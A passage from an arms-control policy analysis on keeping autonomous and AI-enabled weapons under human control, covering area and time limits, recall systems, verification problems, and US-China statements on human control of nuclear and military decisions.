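Limits on area and duration are easier for a rival to observe. A navy can program its boats to stay inside one stretch of sea and shut down after six hours, or give them only six hours of fuel, which works even if the software fails. The rival cannot read the program, but it can track the boats with satellites and patrol aircraft. CNAS suggests that governments declare some places off limits to autonomous weapons, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes and areas where territorial claims overlap. Agreement would be hardest in disputed waters, where it is most needed, because a government may fear that keeping its machines out would look like giving up its claim.

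A state that wants to frighten a rival might welcome a limit on area. Autonomous boats that never leave a strait endanger only the ships that enter it, so the danger depends on what the rival does, as Schelling required. A time limit is less useful, because someone has to decide whether to send more boats when the fuel runs out, and the rival can hope that person will decide not to.

Monitoring lets the owner see what a weapon is doing and whether its performance is getting worse. If the weapon has no radio link, the owner learns this only when it comes back. A rival would see the results only if the owner shared them. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes that military officials report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits.

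CNAS also considers marking weapons with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. It compares this to a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. But unlike visible missiles, a painted stripe doesn't prove what a boat's software can do. A state could mark remotely piloted boats as autonomous at almost no cost, so marking would help a state that was bluffing as much as one that was honest.

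### Recall and human control

A recall system can send a weapon an order to stop, or the weapon can be designed to stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. The second design is safer if the link breaks, but an enemy could disable the weapon by jamming the link. Without any link, fighting may continue after leaders have agreed to end it. CNAS notes that this problem is old, citing the Battle of New Orleans, which armies fought in 1815 because news of a peace treaty had not reached them.

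A state can prove that it has a recall switch much more easily than it can prove that it lacks one. To reassure a rival, it can order 50 boats to turn round together while the rival watches, which shows that they can receive orders. A state that wants to frighten a rival with boats it cannot recall has no equivalent demonstration, because boats that sail on may have a switch that nobody used.

Verifying that a person controls a weapon is much harder than verifying most nuclear agreements. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No similar measurement can show that a trained model will wait for a human order.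 Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets a specification, but Bucknall and colleagues describe the methods for doing so as badly underdeveloped for complex AI systems.

Rules about hardware can partly avoid the problem. One CNAS proposal would require a human crew on any nuclear delivery vehicle meant to return, such as a bomber or submarine. An inspector can check a cockpit more easily than code, although the presence of a crew does not prove that it controls the weapons.

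### Two plans for working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues ask which areas of AI safety research rival states could work on together. They consider four risks: joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

They then assess these risks in verification, shared protocols, research infrastructure and evaluation. They judge verification research and protocols the least difficult to cooperate on. Verification mostly confirms claims that a state has already made, so it need not improve anyone's AI. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A rival might still sabotage a jointly built verification tool to fake compliance later, so they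 suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find faults. Protocols record what both sides already know. Evaluation is riskier, partly because some techniques for drawing out a model's best performance in tests also make it more capable in use.

This ranking reflects what a state might lose by cooperating. A state that wanted to seem out of control would probably object little to protocols but strongly to verification, which might show its rival that the weapons were under control. But a state whose weapons really could not be recalled might want verification to succeed. A tool that could certify what a boat's software does could also certify that the boat accepts no recall order, which such a state cannot now prove.

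RAND is more cautious about technical work with China, partly because studies of how models work internally have already inspired more efficient designs. It prefers discussions of risk management, "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, and incident reporting. China has experience with incident reporting because all three of its existing AI regulations required some form of it. RAND argues that even a few months' lead in technical work could matter, even if Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques on their own.

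RAND also argues for early contact between countries' experts. The United States shared technology for permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union, and RAND thinks earlier contact between the two countries' experts helped make this possible. The lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances favoured it.

Neither plan addresses the possibility that the recipient might prefer its weapons to be unpredictable. Bucknall and colleagues assume that rivals cooperate when both expect to gain. RAND warns that better control could make China more willing to take risks, but does not consider that China might reject it. CNAS comes closer, since it expects some nuclear states to refuse a ban on automatic launch, or to sign it and cheat. However, it attributes this to fear that a first strike would kill their leaders rather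 than to a preference for unpredictable weapons.

### The statement of November 2024

The commitment to human control of nuclear weapons began as a minor addition to American policy. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, recalls suggesting in 2021 that the United States promise not to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He says defence officials reacted with "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out American nuclear policy, included a promise to keep a human in the loop. Britain and France made similar promises that year.

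In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House senior director for arms control, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, but he considers it a success that both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence. Kimball adds that there are still no agreed definitions of human control and no way to enforce it.

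The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although Bucknall and colleagues describe it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. McGuire thinks a wider ban would be a mistake, because AI could greatly improve early warning. The statement does not apply to conventional drones.

It makes an automated nuclear threat more awkward, because either government would contradict its own public position by announcing one. But it cannot stop either government from secretly automating a launch.

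Russia has joined neither the Western promise nor the American and Chinese one. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes "modest progress" towards agreement among nuclear-armed states and gives China as the example. ChinaTalk's introduction to its interview claims that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not, which would fit the fear of a first strike that led to Perimeter. There has also been little recent effort to persuade Russia to join. According to Kimball, the Trump administration has failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons since the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

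### Declarations and proposals

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers conventional weapons too. The United States launched it in February 2023. It is non-binding and calls on states to test military AI rigorously and to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, more than 50 governments had endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners, but China and Russia had not. Shoker and colleagues describe China's own Global AI Initiative, from October 2023, as an alternative to the declaration.

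A government that endorses the Declaration tells its rivals that it ought to be able to switch its weapons off, so it would have trouble claiming later that nobody could stop them. Refusing to endorse it is weaker evidence of a government's position, since the government may just not want to join an American project, and China had already condemned, in its 2022 working paper, weapons that nobody can terminate.

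An early version of the Declaration stated that governments should keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final text does not mention nuclear weapons, as Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The United States kept the same commitment in its own policy, so a wish to allow launches without human control is unlikely to explain the omission.

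CNAS proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and to signal their movements. The new agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near those of other countries. Such rules are useful because outsiders can see whether a drone obeys them, even though they cannot see its code. Governments could also warn each other before sending autonomous weapons into disputed areas.

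One possible rule is that an autonomous ship fires only if someone fires at it first. If every state followed this rule and no machine malfunctioned, no machine would start a fight. The rule would be an automatic threat in Schelling's sense, with a stated trigger and an obvious way to stay safe, which is not to fire first. A state whose boats behaved erratically would keep breaking the rule in public. CNAS does not expect such an agreement to solve everything. American and Chinese ships and aircraft have had repeated incidents despite agreements in 1998 and 2014, and submarine crews abandoned the old rules of naval warfare in the First World War because surfacing to obey them was too dangerous.

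Schwartz and Horowitz propose a multilateral ban on automated nuclear launch, which each country would write into its own law. They accept that verifying the ban may be impossible, but think a formal public commitment would make the consequences of breaking it worse. Separately, they suggest that states announce that they will impose penalties, such as sanctions, on anyone they catch building such a system.

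The ban might work better against coercion than its poor verification suggests. A state can hide an automated system from inspectors, but to use it as a threat, the state has to tell its rival about it and so admit that it has broken the treaty. It could hint instead, but that would be less convincing. A state that wanted the system only to ensure retaliation would lose much less by keeping it secret. The ban would also do little to restrain a government that was losing a war and no longer cared about its reputation.

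### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Xi visited the White House in September 2026. In its account of the meeting, China stated that "AI must be kept under human control," while the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), and according to Lonergan, the new arrangements include no verification or enforcement.

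Just before the summit, American and Chinese security experts described a possible use for such a channel. They warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

A channel like this could weaken a threat based on erratic drones without changing the drones. In the earlier example, drones needed about a 20 per cent chance of attacking to deter a rival, because only one attack in twenty led to a major war. If a quick telephone call halved the danger of escalation, to one attack in forty, the drones would need about a 40 per cent chance of attacking. A state that relied on such drones would have a reason to refuse the line or leave it unanswered.

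Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers more than nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how it will work. As Bessent describes it, the understanding requires human involvement only at the launch, so it would still permit a commander to send out drones that nobody can recall. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

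### The reasons governments give

No government in this record has said it refuses control methods because unpredictable weapons frighten its rivals. Governments and their advisers give more ordinary reasons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists the speed of technical change, the role of private companies, and a wish to stay flexible while a technology is new. Perry World House, a research centre that Horowitz directs, thinks people often overstate these obstacles. Armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement would not go out of date as quickly as the models do. Because much military AI comes from companies, some standards for testing it are already public and easy to cite in an agreement.

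Competition is another reason. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the two leaders' differing positions on AI. McGuire gives a military reason in ChinaTalk's interview. He expects armed forces to need fully autonomous weapons eventually and thinks a promise never to have them is probably unworkable, though he still wants those weapons to be secure and reliable.

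This silence about unpredictability is weak evidence, partly because there are few real refusals on record. Experts wrote most of these proposals, and governments have mostly not had to answer them. The American and Chinese governments, which have talked the most, are also among those with the least reason to refuse. Nobody appears to have publicly offered Russia or North Korea a way to recall its drones.

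Governments' voluntary promises are somewhat more informative. The United States and China have both said publicly that people must stay in control. Such promises are easy to make, but a government that wanted its rival to fear a loss of control would have done better to say nothing.

Bucknall and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for code locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, despite Khrushchev's talk of automatic rockets. Early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and RAND considers the cooperation a success.
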